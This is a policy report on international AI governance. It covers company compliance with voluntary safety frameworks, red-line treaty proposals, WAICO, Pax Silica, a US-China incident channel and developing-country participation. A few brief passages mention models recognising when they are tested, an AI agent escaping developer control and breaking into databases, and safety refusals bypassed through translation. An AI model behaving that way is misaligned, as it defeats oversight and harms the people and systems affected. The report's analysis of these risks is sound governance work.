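Publishing a safety framework was the easiest Seoul promise to check, and many companies missed the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found after the Paris summit that most of the 16 original signatories had not met every part of the promise. Nine months later, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories had still published no framework, including all three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

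Three larger studies looked at promises in more detail. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier set of promises, which companies began making to the American government in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the documents that companies published after Seoul. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced how companies later changed those documents.

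| Study | Sample | Scoring method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, eight promises | 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 | Average score 53%, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power | Median score 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
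| Zhu | 12 pairs of successive versions, from seven developers | 710 commitments, each coded as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added | 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them |

Two members of Wang's team scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores before discussing the rest. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numerical values a thief would need to copy a model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because even if the other five companies had all matched the best score of 66.7%, the average would have been only 21%.

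A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have good security that it prefers not to describe. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that make neither passed automatically.

Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. No framework scored above 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, although thresholds were central to the Seoul commitments. All 12 scored zero on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The benchmark is demanding, and some of the same researchers helped write the proposal it is based on. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low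 marks.

Zhu's study is the most relevant to whether a promise lasts. Google DeepMind, for example, once tied a threshold to AI that makes research progress about twice as fast as in 2020–2024. It later replaced that figure with "historical rates", which are much harder to test against. In its announcement, the company described its capability levels as "sharpened". Companies did not clearly announce 64% of the changes Zhu examined. That figure falls to 30% if a general hint counts as an announcement. Companies were more likely to leave a weakening unannounced (70%) than a strengthening (52%). xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with its promise in Seoul to give reasons for changes.

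The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, just under half of all changes weakened a commitment. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. Some commitments may have been weakened for good reasons, such as a test that had stopped working.

Legal duties have not yet made revisions noticeably clearer. Companies failed to clearly announce 60% of the changes they made before SB 53 took effect and 67% of those they made after, though the difference means little with only eight pairs of versions. Zhu argues that the law should require companies to list every material change and its direction, rather than justify their changes, because a company can explain its general thinking without listing what it altered.

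The three studies show that voluntary promises led companies to publish a good deal, much of it vague and open to quiet revision. They cannot show how often a company skipped a test it had promised to run, because none of them could observe what happened inside the companies.

### The call for red lines

Some campaigners want governments to go beyond disclosure and ban certain kinds of AI by treaty. In September 2025, Maria Ressa launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech at the UN General Assembly. A red line is a hard limit on what AI systems may do or what people may use them for, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission. The call's signatories asked governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026, but governments had not done so by early December.

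Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* describes a meeting during the same Assembly session where the physicist Anthony Aguirre defended the idea. Asked whether red lines would stop innovation, he replied that unregulated development was not the same as progress. He pointed to nuclear technology, where diplomacy had helped prevent the worst outcomes. Other specialists have proposed copying nuclear institutions more closely, with an international inspectorate or a treaty limiting who may build the most dangerous systems.

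The evidence on voluntary promises supports part of the case for a treaty. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their own risks against those of competitors, so if one company relaxes its standards, the others can do the same without breaking their frameworks. A treaty could set a minimum standard that applies regardless of what competitors do, and could cover countries whose developers have published no frameworks.

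Domestic laws are also easy to undo. Federal law prevails over SB 53 where the two conflict, and a discussion draft in Congress would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A government can withdraw from a treaty, but it usually has to give notice and explain its decision to the other parties.

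### Verification, speed and refusal by the great powers

The technical objection is that nobody could check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but an AI model is a set of files that its owner can copy in minutes. Testing the model is not enough either, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) makes this objection.

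Advocates of a treaty can answer that inspectors could check the hardware instead. Training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are difficult to hide, and both the EU and California already use computing thresholds. Inspectors could compare a developer's declared training runs with its chips and electricity use. This would work fairly well for a limit on training very large models but badly for a ban on particular uses, because a finished model needs far less hardware to run, and better training methods keep reducing the computing power a given ability requires.

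Treaties are also slow. SB 53 became law 16 months after the Seoul commitments, while the Council of Europe convention was still not in force 27 months after it opened for signature in September 2024. By then, newer models had replaced several generations of older ones. Negotiators could reduce this problem by putting lasting principles in the treaty and technical limits in an annex that experts update. A narrow ban, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons, also stays relevant longer than a test method because it makes sense whatever the next model can do.

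The hardest objection to answer is that the most powerful states refuse binding rules. Aguirre described support for red lines as "a very strong consensus", but that consensus does not include the governments that matter most. The United States and Russia both argued against international control at the Security Council in September 2026, and a treaty without the United States would not bind the country where most leading developers are based.

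Dario Amodei proposes starting with limits that every government already wants, such as a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. That might bring in the United States and China, but it would leave out loss of control, where there is more disagreement. Other states could go ahead without the great powers and make compliance a condition of selling AI in their markets. If the market was large enough, American companies would then have a reason to comply even if their government never joined. The EU's market is large enough, and its AI Act already works this way. California has leverage because many of the leading American developers are based there. For the next few years, the EU and California laws are likely to constrain frontier developers more than any treaty that governments could realistically conclude.

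## Organisations and agreements led by China and the United States

China and 28 other countries signed a treaty on AI in Shanghai in July 2026. It creates WAICO, an organisation that will mainly help its members acquire and use AI. The United States has brought partners together on chip supplies and American technology through non-binding texts. Neither project appears to oblige any AI developer to make its models safer. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to contact each other about AI incidents.

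### How China created WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Tanner and colleagues recount that President Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. The idea goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that China issued in 2023. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, identifies two of these principles as the groundwork for WAICO: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the idea that AI should be a global public good.

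Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the treaty for China on 16 July 2026, and the deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan were among the other signatories. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is separate from the UN. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

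### What the founding agreement sets up

The agreement gives WAICO two main organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. According to SESEC, any state can join WAICO, whereas outsiders need an invitation to join the Council of Europe convention.

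WAICO's stated aim is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its functions include harmonising technical standards, helping different AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states.

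China has announced three priorities for the organisation, which the state broadcaster set out in CCTV's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026):

- capacity building, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy and technology
- matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it
- support for the UN's work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact

Neither the ministry nor CCTV explained who will pay for WAICO. If most of the money comes from China, the Secretariat will find it hard to act against Chinese wishes. Equal contributions would avoid that problem but would burden Lesotho far more than Russia. CCTV reported that the agreement covers decision-making but did not describe the voting rules, so it is unclear whether the Council could bind a member that disagreed.

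### From 29 signatories to 38 founding members

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, two weeks after the ceremony. SESEC lists all 37 signatories by region and counts Russia under Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
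| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said there were 38 founding members by 9 November, Xinhua reported. He did not name the latest one.

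The 37 named countries cover nearly half of the world's land and population, according to a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites. China itself accounts for much of that population, but the list also includes Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, so WAICO extends beyond China's closest partners. The list does not include India or any member of the G7 or the EU.

### Ratification and entry into force

China calls every signatory a founding member, but most of them have probably signed the agreement without ratifying it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Guo said this made China the first country to do so.

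Russia followed within two weeks. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China. Acceptance serves the same purpose as ratification.

The treaty was probably still not in force in early December. On 9 November Guo described WAICO as in preparation and said China wanted to bring it into operation. By the end of that month, only China and Russia were known to have consented to be bound by the treaty. China has not publicised how many ratifications it needs. Until it takes effect, signatories such as Kenya do not have the duties of members.

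### What WAICO asks of AI developers

Official descriptions of the agreement mention no safety duty for companies. CCTV told governments that joining would not place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development or affect their cooperation with other countries.

If a company in Malaysia discovered that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, WAICO would have reason to discuss the case, because Malaysia is a member and safe AI is one of WAICO's aims. But the published descriptions of WAICO include no rule that would require the company to report its finding or the Malaysian government to stop the release. The EU AI Act would impose duties on the company if it sold the model in Europe.

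WAICO's Council could still set up a working group on testing or incident reporting. China has some interest in both subjects. Specialists at the Brookings discussion in July 2026 noted that Chinese law uses the categories of risk found in the international scientific reports: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. They disagreed about whether Chinese officials would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing evidence of AI with general human-level abilities. That month, a Chinese research academy launched an initiative to pool methods of evaluating models, but at an ITU conference in Geneva rather than through WAICO.

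### China's case for WAICO and its critics

Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Most countries cannot build a frontier model, and few of them have a say in the G7 or the OECD. China offers them training and a seat on a decision-making body. It also promotes its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Guterres gave the argument some support when he said at the opening of the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

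China's offer appears to be attractive. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in South-East Asia by helping countries build AI capacity, and that it presented itself as speaking for countries left behind in the AI race, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Seven of the named members are from that region.

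Participants at the Brookings discussion said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and complained that few senior figures had signed. They thought China had built up other countries' abilities mainly by releasing open models, which anyone can download without joining WAICO. They also said that few African countries took part, but ten of the original 29 signatories are African, and three more African countries signed at the end of July.

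The complaint about commitments is stronger, because China has published no budget for WAICO's training programmes and none of the three priorities has a target. But WAICO had not yet begun work in November and could still acquire both. Its first Council meeting will be a better test of its commitments than the signing ceremony.

SESEC worries instead that WAICO could do too much. Most members have limited technical abilities, so an open forum could in practice lead them to adopt Chinese standards. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme to build infrastructure abroad.

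Standards could spread without any Council vote. For example, a ministry in Ethiopia might send its staff on a Chinese training course, build a tax service on a Chinese model and then base its next contract on the technical specifications its staff already know. A European supplier would have to adapt its product or lose the sale. China could also ask WAICO members to vote for its proposals at ISO.

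This is still a prediction, and SESEC leaves the question open. SESEC is a European project, and European standards bodies compete with Chinese ones for influence, so it has reason to be alert to the danger. Chinese standards are not necessarily less safe. A member with no test methods of its own might be better off with Chinese ones than with none, provided it could also check Chinese models using methods from elsewhere.

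### Pax Silica and the June statement on AI opportunity

The main American alternative is Pax Silica, which concerns the supply of hardware. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, the metals that many electronic components require. Ten partners joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: the EU, three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama) and Kazakhstan. They brought the total to 24, including India. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

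The summit also produced a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. Tanner and colleagues describe it as an agreement on a "pro-growth approach to AI" and mention no safety commitment in it.

Pax Silica is meant to provide mostly security of supply. Partners that sign the declaration hope for a reliable flow of chips, and they make no promise about how their companies test the models that run on those chips. Partners do not have to share American views on regulation. The EU, for example, joined five weeks before its AI Office gained the power to fine American developers.

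On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a platform that would verify the origin of semiconductors, AI equipment and critical minerals and speed up their shipment. The platform will start with Panama's ports and customs service. Any future treaty limiting the training of very large models would need records of where advanced chips had gone, and a platform like this could supply some of them. But the department designed the platform to speed up trade, and countries outside Pax Silica would have little reason to trust records that the United States controlled.

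### Voluntary safety measures in Washington

The United States deals with frontier models mostly through voluntary arrangements with its companies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which models the order covers. Developers of those models may give the federal government access for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences or permits.

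Early access would allow officials to look for dangerous abilities, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST a consultative role. NIST's testing institute, CAISI, has its own agreements to evaluate models from five companies before release, and it is unclear whether the two schemes will be connected.

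The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so a company that broke a promise made under it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government.

### The case for partnership without global oversight

American officials told the UN talks in Geneva in July 2026 that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW. On this view, countries gain most from AI by adopting it quickly, and a partnership can help them do so without waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree on rules. Michael Kratsios's warning to the Security Council about a drift towards global governance is part of the same argument. Supporters can also point out that Pax Silica went from its launch to 24 signatories in about six months, while the Council of Europe convention still lacked the ratifications it needed after two years.

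That comparison makes Pax Silica look somewhat better than it is, because signing a non-binding declaration commits a government to very little. Participants at the Brookings discussion wondered what the initiative offered, since it had no public framework or roadmap, and thought its funding was small for its ambitions.

In June the American government had also given its partners a reason to worry by cutting off two Anthropic models worldwide for 18 days. Many Pax Silica signatories have since sought reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, according to the Brookings participants. If a hospital in Chile used such a model to sort X-rays, its government, which has signed up to rely on American technology, would have no vote on an American export order and no international body to appeal to. The United States may have had good security reasons for its decision in June,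 but partners without oversight have to take those reasons on trust.

### Countries in both camps

Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. It joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO treaty three weeks later. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev then praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference and predicted that WAICO could become a leading institution. Kazakhstan had also copied much of the EU AI Act's structure in its own law in 2025. None of the other nine partners that joined Pax Silica in June is among WAICO's 37 named members. The 34 countries that joined the United States in the statement on AI opportunity are a wider group and may include more WAICO members.

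Several other WAICO members work closely with Western governments on AI. Kenya belongs to the network of AI testing institutes alongside the United States and Britain. Georgia has signed the Council of Europe convention.

It is legally easy for a country to join both groups, because Pax Silica is non-binding and China has told WAICO's members that they may cooperate with whomever they like. Companies are also mixing suppliers, and some use Chinese models where American ones are expensive or hard to obtain. Still, several Brookings participants feared that the two projects together would encourage governments to treat AI rules as a contest between two blocs. Kazakhstan's choice is evidence that a country can resist this, at least while neither side demands loyalty.

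### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. When the visit ended on 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The countries also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about advanced AI and planned the next high-level exchange on its risks and benefits for November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for the channel the next day in a one-page statement, which *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) called light on details.

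Neither government publicly named the office that would make or take a call, defined an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Under the agreement as announced, the two governments promised to create a means of contact, and each is free to decide when to use it.

A channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control in California and broke into a Chinese electricity company, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the American government. An early call could clarify what had happened and help both sides stop the agent. Some experts told Wu that the summit's modest steps were important because working groups can keep such problems from escalating.

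Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. They were probably able to agree to set up a channel because it did not require them to share a view of the danger. Rules on how companies train or test their models would have been much harder to agree on.

The channel also depends on what the two governments know. American officials can pass on news of an incident only if the company tells them or they detect it themselves, and California's reporting law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. An incident with an open-weight model would be even harder to detect, because a Chinese developer may not know who in the United States has downloaded its model or what they have done with it. The Brookings participants had said the two countries needed to cooperate on incidents of this kind.

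Other countries are not part of the arrangement. If an American company's agent broke into another Australian government database, Australia would still depend on the company or the US government to warn it.

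## Who is missing from AI rule-making and what developing countries ask for

In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of seven major international AI initiatives. Most of the 118 are in the Global South. Many more countries have since joined an AI initiative, but few developing countries have the money, specialists or access to models needed to change the rules.

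### How the UN counted 118 absent countries

The finding comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a group of experts that the secretary-general had appointed the year before. They looked at seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention (2022–2024)
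- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that promotes responsible AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)

The advisory body counted a country only if the country itself had endorsed the relevant texts. An endorsement by the EU or the African Union did not count for its member states.

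| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

Another 21 countries had joined only one initiative. Only the G7 members had joined all seven, because no other country could join the G7 statement. Without that statement, the number of absent countries would still be 118, since every G7 member had also joined the other six initiatives.

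The decision to leave out the UN's own texts matters more, because UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024 would have brought in nearly every country. The advisory body wanted a larger role for the UN, so it had some interest in a measure that showed how exclusive the alternatives were. Still, most of the detailed work on frontier AI had taken place in those alternatives, without the countries in the table.

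### Participation since 2024

The advisory body's count ends with the Seoul summit. Participation in later bodies and texts has been wider but uneven, as the number of African countries shows.

| Body or text | Countries taking part | African countries |
|---|---|---|
| Paris statement | 58 | 7 |
| New Delhi declaration | 87 when first published | 12 |
| UN Scientific Panel | 37, by members' nationality | 8 |
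| Council of Europe convention | 20 signatories, besides the EU | 0 |
| Network of AI testing institutes | 9, besides the EU | 1 |
| WAICO | 37 named signatories | 13 |

New Delhi and WAICO have the most African participants, but at least 26 of Africa's 54 countries are on neither list. That minimum assumes that the two lists do not overlap and that every later, unnamed member is African.

Including the Global Dialogue would change the total the most. Delegations from 163 countries went to Geneva, so only about 30 countries would be left that had not taken part in anything. But the delegates had nothing to endorse or reject, so the lower number would not mean that 88 more countries had helped to write a rule.

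### Why a seat does not bring influence

At a 2025 ITU meeting on AI governance, 76% of the more than 9,000 participants came from developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue*. Yet the ITU concluded in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that a few countries still dominated agenda-setting and that over 100 had "no meaningful voice".

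One reason is that some delegations are small. In Geneva, up to two thematic discussions ran at once, so a country with one delegate had to miss part of the programme, even though the organisers had tried to make the schedule manageable for small delegations. Many other conferences run far more sessions in parallel.

Travel is another obstacle. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue, support for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary contributions. It lists four contributors for 2026: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. No large AI company or G7 government is among them. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also mentions visas and late agendas as barriers. Late agendas make the visa problem worse, because a speaker invited a week before the meeting may not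 have time to obtain one. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions asked the UN to help with visas and to settle any panel changes at least two weeks in advance.

A delegate also needs specialists at home who can read a technical draft and suggest better wording. Rich countries can draw on testing institutes, universities and companies, while one official in a small ministry may be responsible for AI, telecommunications and data protection. The difference is greatest in standards organisations, which do not pay experts for their months of work.

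Influence depends heavily on who drafts the text, and developing countries now have some role in drafting. El Salvador's ambassador co-wrote the summary of the Geneva session. In October 2026 the General Assembly's president appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state with about 50,000 people, to run the New York session with Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The co-chairs decide which points to describe as agreed. In other forums, developing countries often take part only by invitation. France brought India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt into the G7's discussions in 2026, as Tanner and colleagues note, but a later host does not have to invite them.

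A government that cannot examine a model must rely on what its developer discloses. Even Britain's institute depends on companies' goodwill for early access. A country with no institute usually first sees a frontier model when it goes on sale, and may have no one who can test it even then.

### The consultation before Geneva

The UN received 1,532 written submissions before the first Global Dialogue. Governments were the only group that put capacity building first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Most other groups, including companies, researchers and campaigners, put safety first.

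The ITU grouped submissions by type of organisation, not by countries' income, so its "governments" category includes both rich and poor countries. The published results therefore do not show that developing countries want capacity building and rich countries want safety.

The other answers did not come mainly from the West either. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society was the largest group. If each of the UN's 193 members had sent one submission, governments would account for 13% of the total, and people and organisations outside government in Asia and Africa would account for over a third. Many of them may have put safety first, but confirming this would require a breakdown by both region and group. Asia also includes rich countries such as Japan and Singapore.

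The word "ranked" is also misleading. Davies explains that respondents could choose up to four priorities without putting them in order. A group's top priority was therefore presumably the one its respondents chose most often, and a government could choose both capacity building and safety. The ITU's announcement gives no percentages, so the gap between the two could be large or very small.

One African submission, the Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input*, calls for safe and trustworthy AI in Africa, citing deepfakes and threats to elections. It also calls for training for the public and officials.

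The consultation shows that governments as a group care a great deal about capacity building. Its respondents volunteered, so the results can't be used to infer what the public in developing countries thinks.

### What developing countries ask for

Capacity building was one of the Geneva co-chairs' areas of agreement. Campaigners from the Global South have made specific demands, which their governments may not share.

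**Computing power.** Developing countries want affordable access to the chips that run AI, and participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools. Testing a model takes some computing power, though far less than training one. A regulator with its own machines can examine an open-weight model without asking the developer's permission. Computing power improves safety only if it is used for safety work, and a ministry could use all of it for other services, such as a chatbot that answers tax questions.

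The civil society report calls for training for regulators and oversight bodies as well as programmers. Trained officials can check a supplier's claims before their country buys a system, and can respond when the system fails. WAICO also promises training.

**Data and local languages.** About 2.2 billion people are offline, and the coalitions point out that these people are also largely absent from AI training data. They doubt that internet access alone will fix this. The gaps may grow because newer models learn partly from the output of older ones. The Global South Alliance's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026) asks for funding for multilingual tests, local benchmarks and regional testing centres, so that countries can evaluate systems before using them in areas such as health, welfare and policing.

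Suppose a health ministry in West Africa wants to put a chatbot in clinics where most patients speak Hausa, a language with much less digital text than English. The developer trained the model to refuse requests for help making poison, but nearly all the training examples were in English, so the model might answer the same request in Hausa. It might also fail to recognise an overdose described in Hausa as an emergency. Hausa-speaking testers could find both faults before the chatbot reached clinics, and the ministry could then delay the purchase or require the developer to fix them.

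The poison problem would extend beyond West Africa, because someone in London could translate a request into Hausa and the answer back. Local testing can therefore also protect people in countries where the language isn't used. The evidence on how common such faults are is mixed. The testing network found only modest differences between languages when it tested AI agents, though its automated graders were less reliable in some languages.

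**Open models.** Governments can run an open-weight model on their own computers, adapt it to local needs and keep it if a foreign supplier or government withdraws access, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls open models "necessary, but not sufficient". Outsiders can also inspect an open model more thoroughly than a closed one. But anyone who downloads it can try to remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Of these demands, this one conflicts most directly with the control of frontier AI, though the conflict is much smaller for models without dangerous abilities.

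The Global Digital Justice Forum wants AI governance to follow the environmental law principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, all countries share a duty, but those that contributed most to a problem and have the most money do more. In its *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), the Global South Alliance asks the UN to track who pays for what. Without these records, a government could announce the same money twice, or count a discount on its own companies' products as aid.

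**A share in writing rules.** The *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* from IHRB, a human rights institute, states that people in low- and middle-income countries must "shape outcomes, not merely observe them". These people know about harms that developers may not notice. For example, if an incident reporting form has categories for power cuts and stock markets but none for mobile-money failures, officials may misclassify a failure that leaves millions of people unable to buy food. Aneja and Gupta propose permanent regional meetings with funding and a mandate to set the Dialogue's priorities. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) more modestly proposes regional consultations, online participation and explicit targets for balance.

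### What has been funded

The UN's advisory body proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a network for capacity building and a global fund for AI. The panel and the dialogue now exist. At the Geneva session, Guterres announced a network for exchange and cooperation on capacity building, but he only urged governments to create the fund, which needs more money than the other proposals. He had already given governments a report on voluntary ways to finance capacity building, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025).

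The value of other activity is harder to judge. In May 2026 the UN opened a "Partnerships Hub", which displayed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives from governments, companies and other groups. These are voluntary, and an announcement does not necessarily bring new money. AI for Good (2026), the ITU's AI programme, launched a laboratory in July to help developing economies expand their use of responsible AI.

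A much larger sum is for bringing people online. ITU announced in *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) that its Partner2Connect coalition, which works on this, had passed its $100 billion target. People need a connection before they can use most AI services, but the total is a poor measure of spending on AI skills and doesn't measure spending on testing at all.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

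The ITU's most prominent new project is the AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. Africa holds eight seats, according to *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026).

The membership list in ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* has 44 names:

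| Members | Number |
|---|---|
| Company executives and investors | 27 |
| National leaders and ministers | 8 |
| Officials of international organisations, including the African Union | 6 |
| Others, such as foundations and an industry association | 3 |

Four of the eight national governments are African: Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. That is an unusually high share, but companies have more than three times as many seats as governments. Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia are members, so African ministers can raise problems directly with major suppliers. The companies could also use the meetings to find customers.

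The ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* describes the AI for Good Global Commission's purpose as finding "practical pathways" to strengthen trust and support responsible innovation. The commission's subjects include access to infrastructure, data in many languages and the concentration of computing power. The overview doesn't mention a fund or any power to make rules. The commission is modeled on an earlier one on broadband, which tracked progress and encouraged investment for more than 15 years.

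Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) doubted that the commission's varied members could agree on concrete goals, and suggested that it might have the most success with internet access. That seems right, because telecommunications companies on the commission can profit from new connections but would gain much less from paying for independent tests of AI models.

### Whether development crowds out frontier risk

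Some people who worry about severe AI risks think a broad agenda leaves too little room to discuss them. Summits last only a few days and produce short declarations, and governments find it easier to agree on training courses than on when a company must hold back a model. The New Delhi summit had seven themes, and its declaration did not mention frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation concedes that the Global Dialogue has a similar difficulty.

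Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, also criticise the development agenda, but for assuming that more access to AI is always good. In their view, putting opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights makes it harder to ask who profits from a "brittle and risky technology". They want disclosure duties and enforceable red lines for frontier companies.

Another proposal is to divide the work between the UN and existing channels. Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly*, a 2024 commentary on a leaked draft of the advisory body's report, supported a UN role in access and capacity building but opposed a broad AI policy role for the UN secretariat because other channels were already at work. Although this would avoid duplication, 118 countries had no part in the main channels at that time, so they would have received help with using AI but had little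 say over its rules.

Supporters of the development agenda argue that wide agreement on safety depends on it, because a government that cannot benefit from AI has little reason to spend scarce money on enforcing limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was based on a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. The advisory body also argued for including every country because incidents cross borders and companies could move to places with weaker rules.

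Development campaigners also ask for limits on dangerous AI. The five coalitions want bans or moratoria on systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting after the Geneva session discussed red lines and a "principle of controllability". In Geneva, Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as joint priorities (Yang, 2026, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*).

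Resistance from powerful governments explains more of the loss of safety content at the summits than competition for time and staff does, though that competition is a real problem, particularly for small ministries. The summit record does not support blaming developing countries. The Seoul ministerial statement covered both inclusion and severe risks, and Barbados, a small island state, later co-hosted a summit specifically on AI safety.

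The idea of a bargain is also untested. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text offers money or computing power in return for a duty to test models or report incidents. Rich countries will have offered little until the global fund exists or the regional computing pools have a budget.

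## How large and middle-income developing countries pursue influence

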